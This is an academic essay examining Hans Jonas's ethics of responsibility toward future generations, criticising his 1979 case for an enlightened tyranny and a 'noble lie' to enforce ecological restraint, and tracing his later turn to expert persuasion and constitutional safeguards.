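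Loewe imagines a generation that decides to use up its resources. People live better for 200 years, and then an environmental catastrophe kills many and leaves the survivors with hard lives that are still worth living. These survivors would never have existed if that generation had conserved its resources, so the decision to use them up does not seem to have harmed them, although most people think it was wrong.

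A total utilitarian can say that it was wrong because conservation would have produced more total well-being, whoever enjoyed it. This explanation does not depend on there being a victim. In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) later tried to bring persons back into the explanation by counting existence as a benefit to those who receive it.

Jonas also doesn't need to identify a victim, because his duty concerns the continued existence of responsible human beings and not the interests of particular ones. Tiarsmith regards this as one of the main advantages of Jonas's theory. But Jonas can then no longer rely on his remark that later people may accuse us of causing their misfortune, since most of them would owe their lives to what we did. His duty also gives no grounds for objecting to a policy that leaves later people much poorer but still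 fully capable of responsibility, whereas a total utilitarian can object to it.

Loewe argues that Jonas's argument fails even for people whose lives fall below the standard of a genuinely human life, because they would gladly give up their claim to that standard in exchange for existing. This shows that nobody has harmed them, but someone may still have done wrong. Utilitarians also distinguish harm from wrongdoing, so the objection is not specific to Jonas.

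Another of Loewe's cases is much harder to answer. Suppose that using resources moderately would lead, after 200 years, to generations who live in constant pain, while using them recklessly would end human life at that point. A total utilitarian would choose extinction, because the sum of well-being in the other future is negative. Jonas seems committed to choosing the painful future, because the duty he defends makes no exception for misery.

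Jonas put existence first because, he wrote, there "will always" be "a new chance to the human essence" as long as the species survives. That is a good answer to someone who predicts only hard times, since people have recovered from terrible ones, but it doesn't apply to Loewe's case, which rules out recovery. Jonas would have done better to say that humanity ought to continue as long as a genuinely human life remains possible.

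### From "is" to "ought"

The most common objection to Jonas's argument, which goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, is that statements about what is the case do not by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. Jonas replied that this is true only if we have already decided that nature contains no value. Physics describes nature as free of value because it leaves purposes out, and Jonas thought philosophers had mistaken this useful method for a discovery about the world.

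Jonas was right that the objection does not prove nature worthless. But he still had to show that nature has worth, and the striving of organisms is weak evidence for this. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis keep themselves alive as persistently as any other organism, and nobody thinks a doctor needs to justify killing them. Tiarsmith, following the philosopher Vittorio Hösle, points out that nature makes good and evil actions equally possible, so we cannot learn from nature which to choose. Jonas did suggest that richer purposes count for more than simpler ones, which would put the patient before the bacteria. But that ranking requires a standard of value beyond simply having purposes.

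The philosopher Angelika Krebs, whom Loewe cites, objects more specifically that something can be valuable to the one who has it without being valuable absolutely. A woman who decides to have no children may care a great deal about her own plans and still think, without contradicting herself, that the world would lose nothing if nobody made plans after her.

The step from being capable of responsibility to having a duty to preserve that capacity has a similar weakness. People who make promises ought to keep them, but it does not follow that they must ensure there will always be people who make promises. Jonas also needed the claim that a world with responsible beings is better than one without them. Many of us believe that, but it is close to what he set out to prove.

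Farrell defends the appeal to biology by arguing that the theories of Kant and the utilitarians provide principles without adequately explaining what goals those principles should serve. He may be right that ethics requires an understanding of what kind of creature a human being is. That understanding can help explain what is good for people who exist, but whether people ought to exist is a different question.

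### What Jonas conceded

Jonas knew that his starting point was open to dispute. In an endnote that Dinneen quotes, he called the axiom about purpose "somewhat of an *argumentum ad hominem*" because it "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". He meant *ad hominem* in the older sense of an argument that appeals to what its audience already accepts, not a personal attack.

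Dinneen infers that Jonas proposed his axioms out of political urgency, not philosophical certainty. The endnote partly supports this reading, but Jonas also wrote there that the preference might restore a balance philosophy had lost under the influence of natural science. He seems to have believed the axiom while knowing he could not prove it.

In the *Esprit* interview, Jonas compared his inference from the capacity for responsibility to the duty to preserve it with the medieval theologian Anselm's attempt to prove God's existence from the idea of God, which he agreed Kant had refuted. He thought his own inference did not have the same flaw, though he said he was not clear whether his logic was sound. He also admitted that the inference involved an initial decision. Somebody who believes in nirvana regards the extinction of the individual self as a higher state, and Jonas said the only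 possible reply is the Western decision in favour of will and individuality. He added that it may be impossible to take the argument any further.

This was a better answer than the paradox Jonas had offered in 1979. It is not contradictory to have the purpose of reaching a state without purposes. A tired person who wants to fall asleep has such a purpose, and a believer in nirvana can claim to have one too.

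The concession does not necessarily defeat Jonas's argument, because every ethical theory rests on some unproven premise. Utilitarians, for example, cannot prove to someone who denies it that happiness is good. Most people probably share Jonas's preference for a world with purposes in it. But he wanted a prohibition that no benefit could outweigh, and a widely shared preference is not enough to justify one. Discourse ethicists later looked for a firmer foundation in the rules of argument itself.

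### Whether weaker grounds are enough

Fairness to future people looks like a less controversial basis, but it does not explain why there should be future people. The American philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose if they did not know which generation they belonged to, and concluded that each generation should save something for the next. Tiarsmith objects that Rawls reached this result only by assuming that people care about their descendants, and so that there will be descendants. A generation that had no children would have no successors to treat unfairly, so fairness has the same gap as the Kantian rule against exhausting the soil.

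Loewe offers a way around this using Kant's principle of respect for persons. Because generations overlap, if the oldest generation makes life impossible for its grandchildren, it wrongs its own children, who are alive and can no longer choose to have families. It also prevents them from doing their duty to those who would have come next. This argument doesn't require the claim that humanity must exist, because the people wronged are already alive.

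An even simpler reason to prevent a sudden catastrophe is that it would kill everyone now alive. Together, these considerations cover nearly every danger that worried Jonas. They give no reason to condemn a generation that freely and unanimously chose to be the last, but no government is likely to face that problem.

These weaker grounds do not support the priority rule in its absolute form. Loewe thinks a Kantian could also reject any policy with a minimal probability of catastrophe. That is doubtful, because living people have claims in favor of such a policy as well as against it. In the earlier example of the disease, respect for persons requires us to consider the 100 million who would die of it as well as those whom the technology might kill. The weaker grounds justify giving great weight to serious forecasts of ruin, but they still allow us to compare risks.

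### Forcing people who disagree

Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, so it matters what a government could use it to justify. Loewe imagines that the last few people on Earth decide not to have children after reading the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. Loewe argues that if humanity has an unconditional duty to exist, somebody who could force these people to reproduce ought to do so, even by rape.

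This conclusion requires the extra premise that people may use any means to fulfil an unconditional duty. Jonas could reject that premise, since his imperative also protects human dignity, and a government that treated people as breeding stock would destroy part of what it was meant to preserve. But he ranked the existence of humanity above the conditions of its life, which makes this reply harder for him to make than for Kant, who put respect for persons first.

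Governments often have to compel people who disagree with them, for example to pay taxes, but they can usually give reasons that do not depend on one view of the universe. A government can defend a limit on pollution because it protects children's lungs, whatever their parents believe, without mentioning purposes in nature. It would need Jonas's metaphysics only to compel people who endangered nobody and were content to have no successors. Those people would have to give up control of their own lives for an axiom that Jonas admitted they could reject without contradiction.

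## The 1979 case that democracies cannot impose restraint

A government that limits what people may buy, burn or build needs either their consent or the power to act without it. In the 1970s, several writers came to doubt that citizens of free and prosperous countries would ever consent. Jonas shared their doubt, and in the fifth chapter of his 1979 book he considered who else could impose the limits.

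### Other doubters in the 1970s

In "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage to the grass, so they all go on adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought appeals to conscience would not stop them. He called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", above all to limit how many children people had.

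The economist Robert Heilbroner, who taught at the New School when Jonas did, was gloomier. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), he feared that countries would get through the shortages and conflicts ahead only under governments that could command more obedience than a democracy can. The political scientist William Ophuls argued in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977) that modern liberty had depended on abundance. Living within ecological limits, he thought, would require giving much more authority to those competent to manage them.

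Wolfgang Harich, a Marxist philosopher in East Germany, argued in *Kommunismus ohne Wachstum?* ("Communism without Growth?", 1975) that communist states were better placed than capitalist ones to end economic growth, because they could ration goods. He gave up Marx's promises of abundance and of a state that would wither away. He was unlikely to be naive about state power, since East Germany had imprisoned him from 1956 to 1964.

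Critics call this eco-authoritarianism, the view that only rule without popular consent can impose the limits needed for environmental survival. The term fits Harich better than Hardin, who wanted a majority to agree to its own coercion. Herdsmen who can vote to limit their herds need a law and someone to enforce it, but not a tyrant. They also have good reason to pass the law, because the pasture they would save is their own. Jonas's problem is harder because most of the people who would benefit from restraint are not yet alive.

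### The search for a power over power

In the English edition, as Dinneen quotes it, Jonas's political argument depends entirely on the assumption that "we live in an apocalyptic situation", in which a universal catastrophe will follow if things continue on their present course. He thought population growth would cause this catastrophe even if people gave up their hopes of affluence. An impoverished humanity would have to plunder the planet merely to survive, until its resources ran out and people died in unimaginable numbers.

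Jonas did not claim to have proved this forecast. He wrote that a philosopher could only listen to the biologists, chemists and economists, and that their quantitative predictions were still uncertain. Under his rule for forecasts of harm, people should act on serious warnings anyway. But a warning that justifies a tax on fuel may not justify ending elections, so the quality of the forecast matters. The rate of world population growth had peaked about ten years before the book came out, although the population was still rising fast.

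Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of the early seventeenth century, had promised that knowledge would give people power over nature. Jonas thought that the promise had come true, but that people had lost control of this power because they could no longer choose not to use it. He argued that they needed a power over that power, so that they could stop before nature's limits forced them to. It would have to come from society as a whole, since no individual's insight, responsibility or fear would be enough. Jonas concluded that people would put the needs of the future ahead of present advantage only under an extremely strict social discipline imposed by political means.

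Jonas considered democracies unfit to impose restraint because they always put present interests first. According to Dinneen, he also criticized the liberal idea of the state, in which government protects people's safety and otherwise interferes with them as little as possible. Citizens of such a state are used to hearing about their rights, and much less about duties it might demand of them. A politician who asked them to be poorer for the sake of people in the twenty-third century would therefore go against their idea of what government is for, as well as their interests.

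Jonas qualified this verdict, writing that democracy was unfit "at least for the moment" and that he was sorry to have to compare only different kinds of tyranny. He also acknowledged that he was leaving out voters' power to call their representatives to order by refusing to re-elect them.

### The passage on tyranny

Jonas thought autocracy had an advantage because its leaders can make decisions without asking the people affected, who can offer only passive resistance. If the officials are reliable, the decisions take effect, including measures that people would never have chosen out of self-interest. A democracy would be unlikely to adopt such measures, especially when they hurt the majority, yet Jonas thought the future would require more and more of them.

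Jonas called these the advantages of any tyranny, but for his purpose it would have to be a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", in the English wording that Dinneen quotes. He left open whether it was more likely to come from the left or the right, but wrote that communist tyranny already existed and was so far the only one on offer. In its techniques of power, it seemed to him better suited to these uncomfortable ends than liberal, capitalist democracy. Jonas later denied that he had wanted a dictatorship, and readers still disagree about what he intended.

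The argument depends mostly on the tyranny being well-intentioned and well-informed. Tyrannies have not usually been either, and Dinneen, who defends Jonas, asks whether any has ever been both. Jonas saw the difficulty. He believed that only an elite could take on responsibility for the distant future, morally and intellectually, and he said that the real problem was how such an elite would form and get the power it needed. He then set aside the question of how it would form and discussed only power, without addressing legitimacy.

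### What Marxism without utopia could offer

Jonas turned to Marxism because he regarded the free economies of the West as the source of the danger, and because Marxists claimed to act for the future of humanity as a whole. They dared to ask the living for any sacrifice for the sake of that future, and they could enforce it where they governed. He asked which system was more likely to prevent a disaster, rather than which gave people the better life. Neither system had set itself that aim, and he described his answer as a first attempt that nobody could yet test.

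Jonas could not adopt Marxism unchanged. Its most eloquent advocate in Germany was Ernst Bloch, author of *The Principle of Hope*, to which Jonas's own title is a reply. Bloch held that people are not yet what they should be and that a classless society would make them so. *Exploring Spiritual Eco-Humanism* (Suárez Muller, 2023) explains that Jonas objected that people cannot bring about such a utopia without violence, and that its promise of abundance assumes nature is inexhaustible. He saw little difference here between communists and capitalists, since both wanted to replace scarcity with plenty through endless growth.

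A useful Marxism would therefore have to give up utopia. The classless society would become a condition for getting humanity through a critical period, not the fulfilment of its dreams. Jonas admitted that this Marxism would be almost unrecognisable and would lose the ideal that had inspired its followers.

Jonas saw a possible advantage in an economy planned around needs, because it has no motive to create new wants and then use up resources satisfying them, as capitalist firms do. But he also recognized that competition makes firms keep their costs down, whereas a state bureaucracy has nothing to lose by wasting materials. He concluded that the pursuit of profit makes production more rational and consumption less so. He also noted that "need" can be defined broadly, since a government can decide that its people need weapons.

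Central direction had a similar drawback. Decisions at the top would take effect throughout the economy, including the bad ones that Jonas assumed would be made. Subordinates in such a system learn to flatter their superiors and lose the habit of improvising, so they are less able to correct mistakes than people in a competitive economy.

The communist ethic of frugality impressed Jonas more. He thought terror was undesirable in itself and unreliable in the long run, so a government demanding lasting sacrifices needed people to identify with it. Communists taught that everyone should live and make sacrifices for the good of the whole, and he thought that even people who professed this belief without holding it were better prepared for hard times than Western consumers. But he pointed out that early capitalists had also been frugal, until they succeeded and forgot it. He suspected that Soviet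 citizens consumed less mainly because their economy produced less. Nobody knew whether they would stay frugal once they had the choice, or whether they would give anything up for other countries.

The remaining advantage was equality. People will accept a smaller ration more readily if they believe everyone gets the same. Where they suspect the privileged are exempt, the state has to use force, and Jonas thought a sense of injustice would make the whole effort fail. But this is an argument for sharing burdens fairly, which does not require a dictatorship. Britain rationed food during and after the Second World War under an elected parliament.

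### The noble lie and the new Machiavelli

Communists had made sacrifices because they expected a better world in return. Jonas asked how long their enthusiasm would last if the goal became permanent austerity, and he considered that their leaders might not tell them the goal had changed. The public would go on making sacrifices for paradise while the leaders knew the sacrifices were only meant to avert ruin. The leaders would then base policy on fear "under the mask of the principle of hope", a phrase Dinneen quotes.

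Plato called such a falsehood a noble lie. In the *Republic*, the rulers tell citizens that a god mixed gold, silver or baser metals into their souls, so that everyone will accept an assigned place in the city. Jonas called mass deception a dangerous game, but wrote that it might be the only way politics would have left to offer. He enjoyed the irony that Marxists, who had made a point of exposing other people's false consciousness, would deliberately produce it, and he said the thought did not frighten him. In an endnote, he recommended the noble lie as a "good stiffener against liberal naiveté".

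Jonas then said that he was on slippery ground and would rather leave the subject to political scientists. He added that they might need a new Machiavelli, the sixteenth-century writer who advised princes on how to gain and keep power, but that this one would have to teach in strict secrecy. It was odd to publish this, because people who have read that their leaders may lie about the purpose of their sacrifices will be harder to deceive.

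Jonas himself identified a more serious obstacle. The plan requires a group of leaders with secret loyalties and aims, who understand the danger while everyone else believes in the utopia. He thought such a group was more likely to form in a free society, where people can reach their own opinions, than in a doctrinaire, totalitarian one. But the group would have much less power in a free society, and Jonas did not explain how it could have both the right insights and the power to rule by decree.

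Marianna Gensabella Furnari, one of the critics Dinneen discusses, calls the appeal to the noble lie self-contradictory because it would use coercion to bring about a responsibility that ought to come from freedom. The lie is hard to reconcile with the rest of Jonas's ethics, because people who go without in return for a false promise of abundance are acting for an expected reward, not out of responsibility for later generations. Jonas could reply that a temporary deception might save a humanity that would be capable of responsibility later. But the dangers he described would last for centuries, so parents would have to pass the lie on to their children, and each generation would grow up unable to judge the most important thing about its own situation.

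Jonas preferred the truth. He wrote that it would be better, morally and in practice, if people understood the danger and voluntarily gave things up for their descendants and for poorer nations, long before they had to. He could not rule this out, because people are hard to understand, but he did not think anyone could responsibly count on it. He expected readers to accuse him of cynicism and declined to defend himself by declaring his good intentions.

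A few pages later, Jonas distinguished between two useful fictions. Belief in utopia would serve the purpose only if leaders had stopped pursuing it. The belief that everyone was making equal sacrifices would work better the truer it was. If people could not bear the truth about utopia, he thought, leaders would have to rely on the good lie. Then he wondered whether he was underestimating people. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire," he wrote, and he thought it might inspire more than just the few. He called this the better hope in dark times.

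### Communist states as they were

So far Jonas had discussed Marxism mostly in the abstract. He then asked how likely actual communist governments were to use their supposed advantages, and most of what he found was discouraging.

Officials in communist countries openly took more than their share of what the economy produced. Jonas thought that power always comes with some corruption, and that it was a bad sign for these countries that the people had no control over their rulers. So he said that the honesty of party members mattered more than that of elected politicians, whom voters can remove. He also mentioned Russian dominance over the other Soviet nations.

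Jonas argued that nations could remain greedy after abolishing private profit, and that a communist country might exploit the raw materials of weaker ones as brutally as any colonial power. His example of national egoism was China's conduct at the 1974 United Nations population conference in Bucharest. China seemed to be limiting its own population successfully, which he called a brilliant example of what a communist regime could do, but it advised poor countries not to let the "imperialists" talk them into doing the same. According to Jonas, China wanted to preserve international tensions that would hurt the imperialists.

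The Soviet Union was also in an arms race with the West that consumed enormous resources, and it could not neglect its people's standard of living while they could see how others lived. Both pressures drove it to expand industry. Jonas said, in substance, that every modern industrial society sins against the Earth, and he included the Soviet Union.

A communist world state would not solve this problem. Jonas thought that such a state could come about only through a world war, and that causing a sudden catastrophe to prevent a gradual one was absurd. Even if the state arose peacefully, rich regions would resent the sacrifices it required and poor regions would resent limits on their development, so both would try to break away. Growth could keep them together for a while by giving everyone something, but growth had to stop.

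Jonas also found communists' faith in technology almost religious. People in the early Soviet Union celebrated tractors and power stations as contributions to socialism. Much later, the Soviet government condemned the idea that population could outgrow the food supply, and announced that science under socialist direction could feed any number of people. Jonas thought it mattered little whether officials believed this, since it guided policy either way.

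His most damaging example was Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist who persuaded Stalin's government to reject genetics. Lysenko taught that plants can pass on traits they acquire from their surroundings. Jonas attributed the doctrine's appeal to the wish to believe that transforming society could also transform human nature. The Soviet Union had all the power of a tyranny, but it left itself badly informed by suppressing genetics for years because the findings were unwelcome.

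### The argument laid out

Jonas did not set out his case in numbered steps. Put in that form, it looks like this:

1. On its present course, technological civilisation is heading for a worldwide catastrophe. (Empirical)
2. People now alive have a duty to prevent this, even at great cost to themselves. (Moral)
3. They can prevent it only if the comfortable majorities in rich countries consume much less, and begin before they feel the harm. (Empirical)
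4. Future people have no vote, and elected governments follow the present interests of those who do. (Empirical)
5. Democracies will therefore not impose the sacrifice in time. (Inference from 3 and 4)
6. A central power that does not depend on consent can impose the sacrifice, and will do so if it is well-intentioned and well-informed. (Empirical)
7. When humanity's future is at stake, a government may impose the sacrifice without consent. (Moral)
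8. A well-intentioned and well-informed tyranny would therefore be a better means of preventing the catastrophe than democracy, and a permissible one. (Conclusion)

Jonas came closest to stating the seventh premise when he wrote that the solution should come about "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", a phrase Dinneen quotes from the book's sixth chapter. The imperative of responsibility implies the second premise but not the seventh. Someone can have a duty that nobody else has the right to enforce, and a government can have the right to enforce a duty without having the right to abolish elections first.

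The third premise limits the argument mainly to dangers that come from ordinary consumption, where nearly everyone would have to give something up. Avoiding nuclear war requires very little sacrifice from ordinary voters, as Jonas knew, and banning an experiment that only a few laboratories can perform requires hardly more. The claim that voters will refuse to make sacrifices is much weaker for these dangers.

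Part of the fourth premise is undeniable. Suárez Muller treats it as a matter of definition that the living set the political agenda in a democracy, and later people depend on their goodwill. But it does not follow that the living care only about themselves. Jonas's own model of responsibility was the care of parents for their children, and parents still care about their children when they vote. He could answer that such care seldom extends beyond grandchildren and rarely outweighs concern about next year's wages. That is plausible, but it is a claim about degree, and Jonas gave no evidence for the word "always".

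### An ideal tyranny and actual democracies

The sixth premise is hard to dispute only because of its last clause. A ruler who wants to prevent the catastrophe, knows how and has the power will probably succeed. The same is true of a well-intentioned and well-informed electorate. The political scientist Kerry Whiteside objects in *Precautionary Politics* (2006) that Jonas compared actual democracies with an idealised communist regime. Dinneen replies that Jonas went on to examine the difficulties of communism in practice and gave examples of real regimes.

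Dinneen is right about the text, since nobody who had read the pages on Bucharest and Lysenko could think that Jonas idealised the Soviet Union or China. But Whiteside's objection survives this correction. Jonas had set democracy aside before he examined any real communist state. When the examination went badly for communism, he needed to go back and ask whether an actual democracy might do better than an actual dictatorship. His own remarks supply all four of the things he should have compared:

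| | As Jonas found it | At its best |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | Present interests come first, but voters can remove bad leaders | People understand the danger and accept limits voluntarily |
| Tyranny | Privilege, an arms race, faith in growth, suppressed science | Rulers understand the danger and impose the right limits |

Jonas's case for tyranny depends on comparing democracy as he found it with tyranny at its best. He refused to count on an enlightened public because he saw little evidence that one would appear. He had no better evidence that enlightened tyrants would appear, and he called agreement among rulers about the right priorities "extremely hypothetical", but he ruled out only democracy.

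Suppose, for illustration, that a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of acting in time, a tyranny of the kind Jonas described has a 90 per cent chance, and any other tyranny has a 5 per cent chance. If one tyranny in ten is of Jonas's kind, the overall chance that a tyranny acts in time is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5 per cent, which is lower than democracy's. Jonas's kind would have to make up about 18 per cent of tyrannies before tyranny had the better chance. Anyone arguing for giving up democracy therefore needs to estimate the share of tyrannies that would be of this kind, and Jonas's own examples suggest that it is low.

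The calculation also favors tyranny because it counts only success in preventing the catastrophe. People who have given up elections cannot easily remove a ruler who turns out to be cruel or mistaken. Jonas warned that with technology we take the first step freely and are slaves to the next ones, and this applies at least as well to dictatorship. His own rule for bad forecasts ought to make people wary of such an experiment, particularly since he wanted to protect their capacity for responsibility as well as their lives. The comparison is not exact, since a single dictatorship does not put all of humanity at risk, but the worldwide discipline he seemed to require would come much closer to doing so.

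Other critics question how Jonas described the alternatives. Lyra Neto (2020), in *Viver é melhor que sonhar*, points out that Jonas judged only representative democracy and never considered citizens governing themselves directly. Lyra Neto also thinks that a centralised state is a product of the technical thinking Jonas wanted to restrain, and that a benevolent tyranny could turn into a "green autocracy" as frightening as the ecological disaster. He finds only a slight preference for socialism in Jonas's book and no definite recommendation of any form of government. Lewis Coyne concludes that Jonas failed to give his ethics a satisfactory political expression.

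Lyra Neto suggests that Jonas distrusted democracy partly because Hitler came to power with popular support. This may be true, but the same history gives equally good reason to fear what happens when voters can no longer remove their leaders. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. They became the largest party, President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, and Hitler then abolished the means by which voters could have removed him.

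In *La sabiduría del temor*, Coronel Tarancón (2023) describes an eco-authoritarian dilemma, in which what is ecologically necessary may be politically intolerable. His solution is the heuristics of fear. He argues that people with a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe will see preventive measures as the lesser evil and accept the authority needed to carry them out. He means to defend Jonas, but his argument weakens the case for tyranny. If fear of a distant danger can persuade people to accept strict limits, it can also persuade them to vote for those limits. If it cannot, the tyrant will have to rely on deception or terror for as long as the danger lasts, and Jonas himself doubted that terror would work for long.

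## What Jonas later said he meant, 1987 to 1993

Jonas accepted the Peace Prize of the German book trade in Frankfurt in October 1987. In his reply to Spaemann, he complained that he had once spoken of a looming "spectre of tyranny" as a warning, but people had taken it as a recommendation, as if he wanted a dictatorship to solve humanity's problems.

Jonas explained that extreme situations leave no time for the slow procedures by which democracies reach decisions, so we must not let matters get that far. On this account, people end up under tyranny if they fail to restrain themselves in time. He expected unchecked self-indulgence to end in a general bankruptcy, in which people would lose their political freedom along with everything else.

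Jonas distinguished political freedom from a freedom that belongs to human beings as a species. People have free hands, language and an imagination that can picture what does not exist, so they can remake the world around them. They will have this freedom as long as they exist. Political freedom, which depends on the first kind, is rare in history, and a society can forfeit it. Jonas said that the first duty of any freedom is to limit itself, and that the freer a society is, the more it depends on people limiting themselves voluntarily. In a parliamentary democracy the government acts for the voters, so each voter shares this duty.

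Jonas's claim about extreme situations is too strong. During the Second World War, Britain postponed its general election and gave ministers sweeping powers, but Parliament kept sitting, and in July 1942 it debated and voted on a motion of no confidence in Churchill's government. Democracies can get through an emergency that people expect to end. But the shortages Jonas feared might last for generations, and a parliament would find it much harder to take back emergency powers after a century than after five years.

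### Persuading the public and binding the legislature

Jonas's alternative to tyranny began with public education. He wanted people who knew the subject, and whose conscience drove them to speak, to join together across disciplines, because no single field covers the whole problem. They would only be pointing out what the public could already see. If they kept at it, public opinion might become strong enough to make even the reluctant give way. He had in mind the sober experts who were already speaking out in America and Europe, not, "God forbid", charismatic leaders. These experts would form a kind of new "International" that nobody could suspect of self-interest.

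In 1979 Jonas had also relied on a small group with the right insights, but that group would rule, possibly by means of a noble lie. The experts he described in 1987 can only tell the truth and hope that people listen. Coronel Tarancón thinks that rational fear, unlike paranoid fear, can give political power some of the legitimacy of scientific knowledge. That is true only up to a point, because a climatologist's knowledge is a good reason to believe her forecast but does not qualify her to decide whose fuel to ration.

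Jonas had some evidence that persuasion could work. In an interview for *Esprit*, he discussed how politicians had received the book (Greisch, Gillen and Jonas, 1991, *De la gnosis al Principio responsabilidad*). Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, had said on television in 1980 that it was part of his holiday reading. Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had quoted it against each other in a parliamentary debate, each side accusing the other of misreading it. The German edition had sold about 30,000 copies before the Peace Prize, and Jonas put the total in 1991 at about 150,000. But he said that turning this interest into laws was a separate problem.

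Jonas thought any consensus among the experts would need the support of constitutional law. He admitted that he knew little about the subject and was passing on what a competent person had told him. A constitution could remove from the free market certain new technologies with especially serious and perhaps irreversible effects on later generations. Only the legislature could approve them, after a long moratorium and by a supermajority. Constitutions already protect individuals' basic rights, and this one would also protect the community's basic duties towards the future. In this field, the law would forbid whatever it did not expressly permit, reversing the normal rule in a free society that people may do whatever the law does not forbid.

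Suppose a parliament has 600 members and a company wants to release a new organism that nobody could recall. Under ordinary law, the company may go ahead unless 301 members vote to stop it. Under Jonas's rule, with a two-thirds threshold, the company would have to wait until 400 members voted to allow the release, so 201 could block it. The moratorium would also give critics time to study the organism before many people's jobs depended on it.

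A rule like this would give serious forecasts of ruin extra weight without requiring a tyrant. In 1979 Jonas had left open who should judge whether such a forecast is serious. Under this rule, a large minority of elected representatives could do so without agreeing on a probability. Voters would not need to be especially unselfish. They would only have to accept the rule before anyone knew which products it would block or earned a living from them.

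But somebody would still have to decide which inventions were dangerous enough for the special procedure, and companies would argue that theirs were not. The rule would also favour existing technology. If 201 members distrusted a new reactor that was meant to replace coal, the coal plants would keep running.

Jonas himself pointed out the rule's most important limit, that it would apply only to new and specific technologies. It would do nothing about harm already under way. Governments dealt with that harm only now and then, for instance through rules on waste disposal, and mostly after people could see and feel the damage. Jonas compared this harm to a flood that keeps rising even if no more water flows in. Holding it back would mean changing how everyone consumed, and he left economists to work out how to do this. He was sure that a solution would require giving up some market freedom,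 but he thought political freedom could survive.

The constitutional rule does not require comfortable majorities to consume less, so it does not address the hardest part of his 1979 argument. It is much better suited to regulating genetic engineering than car exhaust.

Jonas still supported the idea four years later. When Greisch and Gillen mentioned a German plan to write environmental protection into the constitution, he said such protection belonged there as much as human rights did, out of reach of short-term decisions. He also wanted more committees like those that reviewed the ethics of medical research in American hospitals, even at the risk of bureaucracy. If researchers complained that the committees delayed their work, his answer was "so much the better!" In 1994, the year after he died, Germany amended its constitution to make the state protect the natural foundations of life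 with future generations in mind. The new article states a goal but contains none of the moratoria or special majorities that Jonas had described.

### Small disasters as teachers

Jonas hoped that real but smaller catastrophes would frighten people in time to prevent the great one, because he did not expect arguments alone to make them willing to change. In 1987 he said that Chernobyl and the dying forests had already affected most people more than any preaching about foresight, and that worse was to come. He thought it unflattering to human beings that they needed such lessons, but his modest hope rested partly on them. Since disasters of this kind cross borders, they might also unite the capitalist West and the communist East against a common danger.

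Jonas was now relying partly on people's experience of disasters, which asked less of them than the duty to imagine distant evils he had given them in 1979. But experience helps only with dangers that give some warning. A reactor accident can come before a worse one, but some disasters have no smaller versions, and people may notice other damage only when it is too late to reverse.

His two examples also turned out differently. West Germany ordered its power stations to cut sulphur emissions in 1983, when fear for the forests was at its height, and the forests did not die, though many people had predicted they would. Jonas had already defended forecasters whose warnings do not come true. "To have been wrong may be their merit", he wrote in 1979, in a passage that Dinneen quotes. It is hard to say how far the emission cuts saved the forests and how far the forecasters had exaggerated the danger.

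Chernobyl, by contrast, turned Italian voters against nuclear power. They rejected it in referendums a few weeks after Jonas's speech, and Italy shut down its reactors and went on burning oil and gas. The voters had learned to fear the kind of accident they had just seen, but not the slower danger of carbon dioxide, which their decision may have made slightly worse.

People disagree about whether frightening messages work. According to Coronel Tarancón, many politicians and journalists prefer to sound hopeful because they assume that talk of apocalypse paralyses people. But he cites a study by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016), who found no evidence that telling people about progress in cutting emissions was effective. The study gives some support to Jonas's preference for warnings, though it does not show that frightened people choose good policies.

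Jonas did not promise a cure, because even the remedies would require new technology with new risks. The work would never be finished and would often amount to patching things up. He ended the speech with the modest hope that the world would remain habitable and that people would go on living in it with dignity. He called this the card he wanted to bet on, although he had forbidden gambling with humanity's future.

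### After the fall of the communist governments

Two years later, the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall. Jonas told Greisch and Gillen that the East's "lamentable" result was one of the great surprises of his life, and that he was not ashamed of this because everyone else had been surprised too. When they asked what political action could realistically achieve, he said he was groping in the dark about which system could bring technology under lasting control.

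Jonas gave the number of children people have as an example. He thought there were already too many people on Earth and that couples should have no more than two children, but that democracies had only weak means of bringing this about. He acknowledged that the question concerned people's intimate lives. He said he had no acceptable solution to offer, and that concluding something must be done is very different from knowing what to do.

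In the same interview Jonas criticised a way of thinking that he had come close to in 1979. He said the Marxist dream of universal happiness could lead to enormous contempt for human dignity, because such an absolute goal seems to justify any means. He supposed that even Stalin had some great end in view. Jonas did not apply this criticism to his own ethics, but the unconditional duty to preserve humanity is also an absolute goal. Anyone who accepts his criticism should also distrust the idea that a government may do whatever prevents the catastrophe.

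Matthias Matussek and Wolfgang Kaden of *Der Spiegel* interviewed Jonas in 1992, and the interview appeared in English as *Closer to the Bitter End* (2002). *Esprit* printed another interview after his death. Its interviewer mentioned the June 1992 United Nations environment conference in Rio de Janeiro, so the interview dates from the last eight months of Jonas's life.

The *Esprit* interviewer said that Jonas had brought to light several advantages of communist societies over Western democracies, and asked whether events had changed his mind. Jonas objected that he had weighed those advantages, not brought them to light. He said he had been sceptical about both systems and still was.

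This is only half right, because in 1979 Jonas did weigh the two systems, but he also concluded that communist tyranny seemed better suited to imposing unpopular limits. Later in the interview, he admitted he had thought a planned economy had better chances in some respects, because it could direct production and hold down consumption. In reality, he said, it could not do what he had expected. He said the socialist countries had polluted more than the profit-seeking West, and that he still did not really understand why the attempt had failed so miserably.

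Jonas had already given much of the explanation in 1979, when he remarked on wasteful bureaucracies and unaccountable rulers. If the people living beside a poisoned river can neither remove the officials responsible nor read about the poison in a newspaper, the officials may well leave it there.

The admission badly weakens the case for tyranny, because Jonas now agreed that communist tyranny had failed at the one task for which he had considered it. If a defender replies that nobody has ever tried a truly well-informed and well-intentioned tyranny, then there is also no evidence that one would work.

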